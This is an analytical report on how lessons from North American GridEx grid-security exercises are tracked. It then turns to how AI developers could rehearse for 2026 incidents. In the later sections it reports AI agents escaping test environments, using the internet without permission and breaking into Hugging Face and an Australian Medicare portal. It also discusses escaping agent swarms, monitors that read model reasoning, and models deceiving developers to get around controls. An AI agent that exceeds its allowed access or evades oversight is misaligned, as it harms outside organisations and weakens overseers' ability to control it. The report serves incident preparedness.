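A cooperative that finds an out-of-date phone number for its Reliability Coordinator can correct it quickly without involving anyone else. Problems that involve several organisations take much longer, because someone has to notice the problem, describe it to the E-ISAC and persuade the people who could fix it, most of whom don't work for NERC. Outsiders see only the end of this process, so they can't easily tell how often it succeeds.

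### How a mistake reaches the public report

The E-ISAC can observe the executive tabletop directly because everyone is in one place, but it can't do the same for distributed play, which happens inside hundreds of organisations. The control team sees the messages that players send to the E-ISAC, but not the argument in a utility's control room about who should send them. The E-ISAC depends on each company's planners to report what happened inside that company.

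Suppose that Cedar Fork, the invented utility, loses its office telephones on the first afternoon. The operators have a working satellite phone, but their number for the Reliability Coordinator's satellite phone is out of service. The lead planner notes this at the hotwash, then records it in the company's own after-action report, along with the name of the employee who must find the right number and his deadline. Cedar Fork keeps this report private because it lists the company's weaknesses.

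The E-ISAC learns about the problem only if the planner mentions it in the after-action survey, which two thirds of organisations left unanswered in 2023. With dozens of other questions to answer, she may write only that the backup communications caused difficulties. The E-ISAC then groups her answer with similar ones, including some from utilities that had no satellite phone at all. The published lesson might be that utilities should test their backup communications. This is good advice, but Cedar Fork's phone could have passed most tests and the company would still have lacked a number to call.

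A public report has to omit some of the detail, because describing each company's failures would help attackers and probably end the survey. But the E-ISAC could keep more of it by asking a few precise questions, such as whether the control room reached its Reliability Coordinator by a backup channel, how long this took and what failed first. It could then publish the totals without revealing anything about any single company.

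Findings from the tabletop take a more direct route, but the participants have a say in how NERC words them. The GridEx VII participants reconvened in late March 2024, more than four months after the tabletop, and agreed on the recommendations. By 2 April, the GridEx programme manager was presenting the results to utilities in Texas. The American Public Power Association reported that participants would also contribute to the GridEx VIII report, which NERC released 102 days after that exercise's tabletop.

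Consulting the participants lets them correct mistakes, and an executive who has agreed to a recommendation will find it harder to dismiss later. But many of them lead the organisations that would have to pay for the changes. A chief executive is more likely to agree that the industry should explore an option than that her company should buy equipment by June. Outsiders can't tell how much the wording changes at this stage, because NERC doesn't publish the drafts.

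### Twelve recommendations and who has to act on them

After GridEx VII, Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons "have no use if we don't put them into practice", according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. One way to judge whether lessons are put into practice is to list the main recommendations and look for public evidence of action on each.

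The table below covers twelve recommendations from the reports on GridEx V to GridEx VIII. It is a selection of the ones that NERC officials and the press have discussed most, and it leaves out minor advice to planners. It follows these rules:

- A recommendation that NERC repeated in a later report counts once.
- The party that has to act is the one whose decision matters most, even if others have to help.
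- Evidence is clear only if an outsider can check it, for example by looking at a new product or a published count. An official's general statement that work has begun isn't enough.
- Recommendations first made in March 2026 are too recent to judge.

| Recommendation | Exercise | Who has to act | Public evidence of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in more small and medium-sized utilities | VII or earlier | E-ISAC | Clear |
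| Bring in more Canadian organisations | VII or earlier | E-ISAC | Clear |
| Consider a directory of satellite phone numbers | VII | E-ISAC | None |
| Improve communication between the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators | VI and VIII | Industry | None; NERC repeated it |
| Coordinate better with gas suppliers | VI | Industry | Some, mainly prompted by winter storms |
| Find ways to maintain voice and data links | VII | Industry | None beyond general statements |
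| Prepare to operate during long market disruptions | VII | Industry | None |
| Settle how grid security emergency orders would work | V | Government | None on the main doubts |
| Improve coordination between federal governments and industry | VII | Government | None beyond general statements |
| Agree how reliable the supply to defence sites has to be | VIII | Government | Too recent |
| Identify legal technology against drones and clarify government support | VIII | Government | Too recent |
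| Clarify and consolidate guidance on drones | VIII | Government | Too recent |

By these rules, three of the recommendations are for the E-ISAC, four for the industry and five for governments. None of the twelve appears to have a published completion date. The E-ISAC has clearly acted on two of its three. Gas coordination, the subject of another recommendation, has advanced somewhat, but for reasons other than the recommendation. There is no public evidence that six others have been completed, and the remaining three are too recent to judge.

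Some of the choices behind these counts are debatable. The satellite phone directory could be assigned to the industry, because utilities would have to supply the phone numbers. Better coordination between governments and the industry requires work from both. Reassigning these two recommendations would change each party's count, but the two clear successes would still belong to the E-ISAC.

The lack of public evidence is also only weak evidence that nothing happened. The E-ISAC would have good reason not to publish a directory of emergency phone numbers, since an attacker could use it to jam the lines with calls. Market operators may have written rules for a long suspension without mentioning GridEx. Daily Energy Insider reported that the E-ISAC was developing an action plan for the GridEx VII recommendations in 2024. The plan may contain dates and names, but the E-ISAC doesn't seem to have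 published it.

### Outreach to small utilities

The recommendation to involve more small utilities is the easiest to trace from start to finish. The E-ISAC responded to the planners' complaints by offering GridEx-in-a-Box and the ready-made tabletop exercise. Michael Ball, who heads the E-ISAC, told SecurityWeek that more small and medium-sized utilities and more Canadian organisations had taken part in 2025, as earlier reports had recommended.

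Outsiders can check both claims at least roughly. The cooperatives' association published its own count, and RTO Insider reproduced NERC's map of participants, which shows the change in each state and province since GridEx VII.

The E-ISAC deserves credit for identifying a problem, acting on it, and seeing the result within two years. But the recommendation concerned the exercise itself, so the E-ISAC could carry it out by changing its own materials. A more popular exercise does not by itself give any utility a spare transformer or a second way to contact its Reliability Coordinator. Most of the recommendations that would directly improve the response to an attack are for organisations that the E-ISAC can't instruct.

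### Communication between the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators

NERC raised the communication roles of the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators as an issue after GridEx VI and again after GridEx VIII, four years later.

This seems easy to fix, because a contact list and an agreed report form require no new technology or law and would cost far less than a single power transformer.

The difficulty is probably that no single organisation is responsible for the whole problem. The council can ask its own members to follow a procedure, but it has no authority over the Reliability Coordinators, which are separate organisations. Several of them belong to market operators with their own boards and member companies. NERC can enforce standards on the Reliability Coordinators, but it doesn't direct the council. Each side can also reasonably believe that its existing arrangements work, because in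 an ordinary storm they mostly do. Reliability Coordinators handle the technical side, chief executives help to remove obstacles, and the two rarely need the same information within minutes.

An informal understanding between a chief executive and a manager at a Reliability Coordinator is also lost when either changes jobs, and four years is long enough for many of them to do so. A procedure therefore has to be in writing, and both sides have to practise it between exercises.

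The industry may have acted on the first recommendation even though NERC repeated it. The two sides may have fixed the problem they found in 2021 and discovered another in 2025. NERC could clear this up by publishing what changed in between. Readers would learn more from a sentence such as "the contact list worked, but the two sides disagreed about who should brief the Energy Department" than from a second call for better communication.

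### Backup voice and data links

NERC's recommendation on backup communications covers two technical problems, of which voice is much easier to solve. NERC's COM-001 standard already requires Reliability Coordinators and transmission operators to have an alternative way to talk that doesn't use the same infrastructure as their everyday system. They have to test it every month, and if the test fails, they have two hours to start repairing it or to designate a replacement. NERC also maintains a hotline that lets Reliability Coordinators hold a joint call.

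These arrangements don't cover everyone who would need to talk after an attack. COM-001, for example, doesn't require a chief executive to have a satellite phone for talking to the council. The government's priority calling service lets registered users get calls through when the telephone network is congested, but not when it has failed. Participants also can't join a hotline if their own connections to it are down.

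A directory of satellite phone numbers would have solved Cedar Fork's problem, and it would close a small gap at almost no cost. *GridEx VII Report* (Sythe, 2024) only suggests considering one. The E-ISAC may have been cautious because, for example, the list would have to be kept secure and up to date, but it could keep the numbers private and still tell utilities whether it decided to go ahead.

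Data links are much harder to replace, because people on satellite phones could read out only a tiny part of what the links carry. A backup link might carry a smaller set of readings, such as the flows on the most important lines and the output of the largest power stations. The companies would have to agree on which readings to include, buy equipment at both ends and check that the backup doesn't depend on the same building or supplier as the main link. Engineers would also have to test whether the Reliability Coordinator's software can produce a useful picture of the grid from so few readings.

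Cancel told reporters that several industry participants had already begun to implement some of the GridEx VII recommendations. He may well have been right, since a company can order satellite equipment on its own. But companies need compatible equipment to communicate with each other, and his statement doesn't show whether neighbouring companies bought it. Daily Energy Insider reported that funding was still an obstacle.

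### Coordination with gas suppliers

Coordination with gas suppliers was a recommendation from GridEx VI, but no company that deals only in gas registered for GridEx VII. Utilities therefore had little chance to practise what NERC had told them to improve. This isn't entirely the E-ISAC's fault, because it can invite a pipeline company but has nothing like NERC's influence over it.

Part of the problem is that NERC enforces reliability standards for electricity, but gas has no equivalent body. A pipeline company follows safety rules, security rules and its contracts. If a power station has bought a cheap service that the company may interrupt, the company can stop deliveries on a cold day without breaking its contract, even if the Reliability Coordinator urgently needs the station.

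In November 2013, the month of GridEx II, FERC confirmed that pipelines and electricity transmission operators could voluntarily share non-public operational information with each other to support reliability. A utility can therefore ask a pipeline company about its emergency plans, but it may not get a full answer.

Real disasters have since done more than GridEx to improve coordination between gas and electricity companies. After a storm caused power cuts in Texas in February 2021, FERC and NERC investigated and asked an industry standards group to bring the two industries together. The group produced 20 recommendations in July 2023. Texas also changed its rules to identify critical gas facilities, so that utilities would know which ones to keep supplied. GridEx's planners had rightly seen the danger and had already included pipeline attacks in their scenarios, but gas companies were free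 to stay away from the exercise. The storm led state lawmakers to impose new duties on them.

### What NERC asked governments to do about drones

The drone recommendations from GridEx VIII are unusually specific about what utilities want from governments. NERC mainly asked the US and Canadian federal governments to work with the industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones. Utility Dive reports that NERC also wanted agencies to clarify which detection methods are available and what government support a utility could expect in an incident or attack. Unmanned Airspace adds that NERC wanted guidance from different agencies consolidated.

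These are modest requests, since NERC did not ask for utilities to be allowed to shoot down drones. Its spokeswoman, Kimberly Mielcarek, said government partners needed to decide the safest and best way to intercept drones over utility sites. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, wants changes that would let companies themselves intercept drones that enter their airspace.

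The difference matters because intercepting a drone can also be dangerous. A drone that loses its radio signal may fall onto a live line or a person, and a jammer can interfere with other equipment. Under NERC's approach, the government decides whether to intercept, but a utility then needs someone with the legal power and equipment to arrive in time. The institute's approach would be quicker but would give thousands of private guards a power that federal law tightly restricts.

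Officials already knew about the threat from drones before GridEx VIII. In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to create a process for restricting drone flights over critical sites, but the agency still had no final rule when the exercise took place nine years later. In 2021, federal law enforcement warned state and local officials about a drone that had crashed the year before, apparently after someone modified it to attack energy infrastructure. The exercise did give utilities a shared example to bring to officials.

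Congress gave state and local police wider drone powers a month after the exercise, but GridEx was probably not the reason. The provision was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had been working on for months, and NERC's report came out three months after Congress acted. The new powers may still meet part of NERC's request, if police near important substations get the training and equipment to use them.

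GridEx IX, in 2027, will be a simple check on progress. Planners who write a drone attack into the events list should be able to name the agency that would stop the drone, give its emergency number and estimate how long the agency would take to arrive. If most still can't, the guidance is still not clear enough to use.

### Cyber Mutual Assistance

The Cyber Mutual Assistance Program suggests that the industry can act quickly on a lesson without the E-ISAC. Utilities have long lent each other line crews after storms, but they had no comparable arrangement for the large cyber attack that GridEx III simulated in November 2015. The next month, hackers broke into three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The ESCC then ordered the programme set up, and it took shape in 2016. By GridEx V, well over a hundred companies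 had joined.

A company that joins names a coordinator and signs a confidentiality agreement. If it suffers an attack, its coordinator can ask the other members for advice, equipment or specialists. Members don't have to respond, which makes joining less risky for a small company that might need its only specialist itself. The agreement also settles the legal questions beforehand, so lawyers don't have to negotiate them during an attack.

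Players in GridEx V used the programme in both regional and national play, according to Security Magazine, so a lesson from one exercise had become part of the response in another within four years. This is the best-documented example of follow-through in the series, although it is impossible to say how much of it was due to GridEx and how much to the attack in Ukraine.

An activation during an exercise still leaves some difficult steps untested, because players can agree that a specialist is on the way and move on. Under the CIP standards, a person normally needs a background check and training before getting access to a utility's most important systems. The standards allow exceptions in emergencies, including a cyber incident that requires outside help, but someone at the affected company has to declare the exception and decide what the specialist may access. The specialist also needs time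 to learn an unfamiliar network.

The programme's biggest limitation is that members would probably lend few people in an attack as large as those in GridEx. Storm crews can travel because a hurricane in Florida leaves Ohio's utilities free to help. But if attackers break in through a supplier that serves half the industry, every member may need its own specialists at the same time. Members could still share what they have learned about the malware, which takes very little effort.

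### Harder scenarios or unfinished work

The record partly supports the idea that recommendations get done when the E-ISAC can act alone and recur when others have to act. Two of the three recommendations addressed to the E-ISAC have clear results. None of the nine addressed to others does, though three of those are too recent to count and one has advanced for other reasons. With so few cases, a single new document on backup communications or market rules could noticeably change this conclusion.

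A better explanation may be that a recommendation is more likely to succeed when a single body can start the work and each new participant brings some benefit. The E-ISAC didn't create Cyber Mutual Assistance, but the utilities' chief executives wanted the programme, their council could organise it, and each company could join without waiting for the rest. To deal with long market disruptions, however, market operators would have to write rules, companies that buy and sell power would argue over the payments, and FERC would have to approve the result. The E-ISAC's own recommendations usually meet both conditions, but so do some of the industry's.

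Recommendations can also recur even when utilities have acted on them, because the planners want each exercise to overwhelm the participants. If utilities buy satellite phones after one exercise, the planners may disable some of the satellites in the next. The resulting report will again recommend better backup communications, though the industry is better prepared than before.

This explanation is convincing for backup communications, because planners can always remove another layer. It is less convincing for the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators. A harder attack gives them more to discuss and less time, but it doesn't erase a contact list or an agreement about who briefs whom. If those arrangements still cause trouble after four years, unfinished work is the more likely reason. The explanation fails more clearly for gas coordination in 2023, because a harder scenario can't explain why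 gas companies didn't register.

The E-ISAC could separate the two explanations by repeating a few injects at the same difficulty. For example, it could give the ESCC and a Reliability Coordinator the same simple piece of conflicting information in every exercise and record how long they take to resolve it. If that time fell while new and harder injects still caused problems, the lessons would be working.

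### What organisers claim

NERC and its partners have often said that lessons from GridEx are being used. In 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, representatives of NERC and the federal government said that GridEx VI had helped the industry prepare for the security threats it then faced, RTO Insider reported. American officials were warning companies about cyber attacks at the time. A utility that had checked its contacts and emergency plans during the exercise the previous November was probably better prepared to respond to such warnings than one that hadn't.

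Kate Ledesma claims more broadly in Security Magazine that GridEx findings and the industry's later actions strengthened crisis communication procedures across the industry. Cyber Mutual Assistance is some evidence for this. But in 2026 NERC was still recommending better communication between the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators, so the improvement must have been uneven.

These officials know far more about the industry's preparations than outsiders do, but they have an interest in the exercise's reputation. Ball's claim about small utilities is the most credible because other people can check it. Cancel could have made his claim about the GridEx VII recommendations as useful as Ball's by saying how many companies had acted on each recommendation, without naming them.

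The best evidence would come from the companies' private after-action reports. A year after each exercise, the E-ISAC could ask lead planners how many corrective actions their company had listed and how many it had completed. If it published only the totals, such as 1,500 of 2,000 actions completed across 200 companies, the public would get some idea of how often companies follow through without learning what their weaknesses are. The figure might be too high because companies would report on their own progress, but it would be better than no figure.

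### Standards, deadlines and named owners

No mandatory NERC standard appears to have resulted from a GridEx finding. The closest candidates are the physical security and supply chain standards. The physical security standard came soon after GridEx II, but FERC ordered it because of the real attack on the Metcalf substation. FERC ordered the supply chain standard in 2016, before the exercise that made suppliers a major theme.

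The data links between control centres are an even closer match. GridEx VII began with their failure, and a NERC standard, CIP-012, protects them. But FERC called for that standard in 2016. In April 2019, seven months before GridEx V, it proposed extending the standard, which protected the data against spying and tampering, to keeping the links available as well. It ordered NERC to do so in January 2020. FERC and the planners of GridEx VII probably recognised the same weakness independently.

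This isn't necessarily a failure, because utilities admit problems more freely if they don't expect each admission to become a rule, and a standard would be a poor way to get chief executives to share a contact list. GridEx may also influence standards indirectly, through engineers who take part in November and join a drafting team the following year. But without a standard, getting utilities to act on the lessons depends more on other forms of pressure, and NERC has used few of them for GridEx.

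NERC doesn't appear to publish a list of GridEx recommendations with their current status. The industry has had such lists for real failures. The joint investigation of the 2003 blackout made 46 recommendations, and the US and Canadian governments published a final report on their implementation in 2006. After the Texas power cuts of 2021, FERC and NERC set target winters for carrying out their recommendations, so anyone could see when one was late.

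Public tracking can also work without the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can't force an airline or a regulator to adopt its recommendations. It addresses each one to a named recipient and publishes whether it considers the response acceptable, so refusals are public. The Department of Transportation has to answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days.

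NERC would have to adapt this approach, because a detailed status report on backup communications could help an attacker. It could still publish the name of the responsible organisation, a target date and a status such as "not started", "under way" or "complete". Government guidance on exercises already recommends an improvement plan that lists each corrective action with its owner and dates, so this would be familiar to many GridEx planners.

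The report on the New Zealand electricity industry's 2026 exercise assigns recommendations to named parties, so each party knows what it has to do and others can ask whether it has done it. This is easier in New Zealand than in North America because one state-owned company, Transpower, owns the national transmission grid and operates the power system, and there are fewer than thirty local network companies. A recommendation about national coordination can go to Transpower, whereas in North America it might concern two federal governments, the ESCC and more than a dozen Reliability Coordinators.

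A named party can still do nothing, and the New Zealand report is too recent to show whether assigning responsibility led to more action. But naming owners is more useful in North America because the industry is larger, so each organisation can more easily assume that another is dealing with the problem. For the recommendation on the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators, NERC could name one person on each side, ask them to agree on a written procedure by the end of 2026, and have them use it in GridEx IX.

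## What frontier AI developers would need to rehearse, and what they have rehearsed so far

GridEx's planners have based their scenarios on real attacks such as Stuxnet and the Metcalf shooting. AI developers could do the same with several of their own incidents from 2026, in which an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. None did damage on the scale of a blackout, but people who had noticed a problem were often slow to tell the people who needed to know.

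### The July attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents in the test got onto the internet, which they were not supposed to use, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The timeline below combines the two companies' accounts.

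| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test but advise that the test can continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff investigate an outage that agents caused, tighten security and restart the tests | |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents break into the company's systems |
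| By 16 July | | Staff detect the attack, inform law enforcement and publish a disclosure, without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the test | |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Staff confirm that the evidence matches their own |
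| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish their own | |

The alert of 27 June would interest an exercise planner most. The security tool worked, and the staff on call correctly traced the activity to the test, but they saw no need to stop it. They were much like a guard at Cedar Fork who treats a cut fence as vandalism. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realise how much the agents had been communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several such signs.

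Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI tightened its security after the outage, and the agents still got out. But a decision to stop would probably have made more senior staff ask what the agents were doing.

OpenAI says its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own judgement, made in hindsight. Even if it is right, the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, so an exercise should test the staff as well as the software.

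### Tracing an incident to a developer

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the attacker used or who ran it. OpenAI noticed its agents' part in the attack only after the FBI had heard about it, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

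By then, OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face about the attack, on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Three days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, a question about it could have revealed the connection three days earlier.

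After a power failure, a Reliability Coordinator can often see which line is out even if the line's owner can't. No organisation appears to have a similar view of what AI developers' agents are doing, so victims and developers have to compare evidence directly. They can do this sooner if they know whom to call and have already agreed what they may share. An exercise could test both by giving each company half the evidence.

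### Warning victims and rival developers

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it found the evidence. Before that, Hugging Face had already needed help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. Its investigators had tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

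OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Developers could prepare this kind of help in advance, but they would need a quick way to check who is asking, because an attacker could pose as a victim.

Rival developers need a warning when the cause of an incident could affect them too. The clearest example involves Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026) traces incidents at these companies and OpenAI to tests run with Irregular. The test environments had live internet access, although the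 models were told they were in a simulation. A Meta or Google model could therefore enter a real company's system after being told that the target was simulated.

Freedom Bunker says that Irregular notified all four developers in late July, and that the developers then made their public disclosures one at a time over seven weeks. These details need confirmation, because the same article wrongly includes the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said its incidents involving Irregular were separate from that attack.

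In GridEx, attackers reach several utilities through one supplier, and AI developers that share a testing company face a similar problem. If the testing company finds a fault while working for one developer, its other customers need to know the same day, since their models may be running in the same kind of environment. But the company's contracts may forbid it to tell one customer about another's problem. An exercise could show whether the company can give a useful warning without naming the customer, and whether the other developers would stop their tests in response.

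Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. However, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

It is also unclear how well the agreement fits an incident like the one in July. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate frontier models, which leaves out attacks by the models themselves. Its category of dangerous capabilities does include offensive cybersecurity and autonomy, so a member might report that its model can break into other companies, but not that it has done so. Even if members report an attack to each other, the agreement does not by itself get a warning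 to a victim outside the Forum.

### Deciding what to pause

OpenAI stopped the models behind the July attack in stages. It began stopping the active test runs on 19 July and blocked the whole test the next day. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down everything that used the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed. A developer that wants to pause a model therefore needs a current list of every place the model is running, much as a utility needs a current list of suppliers who can connect to its systems.

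OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An exercise could easily test this rule, preferably outside working hours, since the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Planners could also check whether the person on call has the authority and technical access to stop an expensive training run.

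Only senior managers can order a wider pause. After another agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused all training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate other software, known as tools. Rivals may keep working during such a pause, which gives managers a reason to wait for more evidence before ordering one. In an exercise, several developers could face this choice at once, and each would have to decide whether to tell the others what it was doing.

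The hardest decisions would involve models that the public uses. The main model in the July attack was internal, so OpenAI could shut it down without cutting off customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. If a commercial model were the main cause of an attack, its developer might have to cut off hospitals and banks that rely on it. A Reliability Coordinator makes a similar choice when it disconnects some customers to protect the grid, but it has clear authority, and utilities have prepared lists of which customers to keep connected. AI developers would need to decide in advance which customers could safely lose service and how much warning those customers would need.

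### Reaching the right people in government

On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it read patients' records. OpenAI found the incident in a review of past agent runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It notified the Australian government on 10 September.

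Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

- OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public.
- The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.
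- They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, five days after the email.
- The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised that delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the agent.

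The nine days that followed were mostly a failure of contact arrangements. OpenAI used a channel that the agency had set up for such reports and checked every day. Each side could say it had followed a normal procedure, but that procedure was meant for researchers reporting bugs and had no quick route to the Prime Minister's office. Players in an exercise would discover this gap if they had to get a reply from a responsible official instead of just recording that they had sent a message.

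Developers also have to be ready to reach far more governments than a utility does. Cedar Fork can keep one form for the Energy Department and one phone number for its state police on hand. An AI agent on the internet can enter a system in any country, and its developer may not know which agency owns it. No developer could rehearse with every government, but it could ask its players to find the right contact in a country chosen on the day of the exercise.

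### Speaking to the public

The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face, in their first public accounts of the July attack, gave materially different descriptions of how the agents had got into Hugging Face. Both companies were still investigating, and neither had necessarily made a mistake. But other companies were using these statements to judge whether they were also at risk, and they could have reached different conclusions depending on which one they read.

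OpenAI later revised its account as it learned more. Dubach argues that such revisions are not a failure if the company dates them, so that readers can see what it knew at each point. Exercise planners could test this by giving the press office a fact that contradicts its first statement and checking whether it publishes a clear correction.

In the Medicare case, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before the government was ready. A developer may want to publish quickly because others could be at risk, while the victim may want time to close the gap the agent used. The two sides could agree on a rule beforehand, such as a fixed number of hours after which either may announce the incident.

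### Exercises held so far

AI developers have practised some of this, though mostly before the incidents of 2026. The closest counterpart to GridEx was a tabletop exercise that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The collaborative is a partnership between companies and governments, run by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, there were more than 50 participants from companies and government agencies.

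According to CISA, the scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, and participants discussed how they would work together and share information. CISA gave no more details at the time, but the Alston Privacy blog says the agency later published the scenario. In the parts the blog describes, attackers use AI to improve their phishing emails and trick an employee into downloading a malicious AI model. These threats are realistic, but they involve a human attacker. In 2026, developers faced a different problem. Their own agents had entered other organisations' systems, and the developers had to admit this to the victims.

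CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second tabletop, hosted by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. This exercise also included international participants. The series has only two exercises, and CISA does not commit to a regular schedule on its page.

The two tabletops did lead to a useful document, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which explains how companies can voluntarily report an AI security incident and how CISA analyses and shares the information. Under the playbook, a partner that uses the web form should also email a representative of the collaborative. This addresses the problem that delayed the Australian warning, since a named person is more likely to notice an urgent message than staff who check a shared inbox once a day. CISA promised to update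 the playbook regularly. The incidents of 2026 would be a good reason to do so, and a third tabletop could test the new version.

Research groups have explored loss of control over AI in more depth. RAND, a policy research organisation, has run a series of exercises set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, presents lessons from a scenario about a robot insurgency. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and AI developers over several imagined years. In 2024, its facilitators published lessons from 43 sessions.

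These exercises are more like GridEx than CISA's two tabletops are, in that they are repeatable and have produced public lessons. They can reveal how competition might push developers into taking risks, but because someone can play the head of an AI developer without working for one, they can't show whether OpenAI's list of emergency contacts is up to date.

Since November 2024, government AI institutes from several countries have also held what they call joint testing exercises, in which they evaluate the same models and compare methods. The results could help a developer decide whether a model is dangerous, but the participants don't practise what to do after a model has attacked someone.

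The Frontier Model Forum is a natural place to look for a joint exercise among developers. The Forum's *Publications* lists papers up to July 2026 on subjects such as securing AI agents and reporting incidents, but no report on a crisis exercise. Its members may have held one privately, in which case other developers and the public have not been able to learn from it.

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through possible disasters. The scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, and someone finding a new way to misuse an available model. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it did not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according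 to Freedom Bunker.

Much of the reported planning concerns the political reaction, including what laws the companies would want Congress to pass after a disaster. Any company would prepare for that, and some of it overlaps with practising what to tell the public, but a plan for influencing legislation would do little to help victims. The reports do not mention a shared exercise in which these companies practised warning each other, or any plan to publish lessons.

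Of these exercises, only CISA's June 2024 tabletop is known to have included more than one company that trains advanced models (Microsoft and OpenAI). The research groups have a better record of repeating their exercises and publishing what they learned. No publicly known exercise combines several developers, a regular schedule and published lessons, as GridEx does for utilities.

### Reporting duties that an exercise could test

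The law now requires developers to send some of their warnings to governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these reports from information sharing among companies and from incident response, and warns that a mechanism designed for all three may suit none of them. For example, an engineer at a rival developer needs technical details within hours, while a regulator may need a fuller account to judge whether the company broke the law.

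Three sets of rules matter most to the large developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. The table applies the deadlines to the two incidents as if each rule had been in force and covered them. It counts from 20 July for the Hugging Face incident and from 12 August for the Medicare incident.

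| Rule | Recipient | Deadline for the first report | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 4 August | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 17 August |

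Some deadlines are shorter for more dangerous incidents. SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

A developer's first difficulty would be deciding whether it has to report at all. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither of these incidents is known to have hurt anyone. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers and a regulator could disagree about whether the July attack met these conditions. They might also disagree about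 whether an internal research model counts under the EU's rules, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

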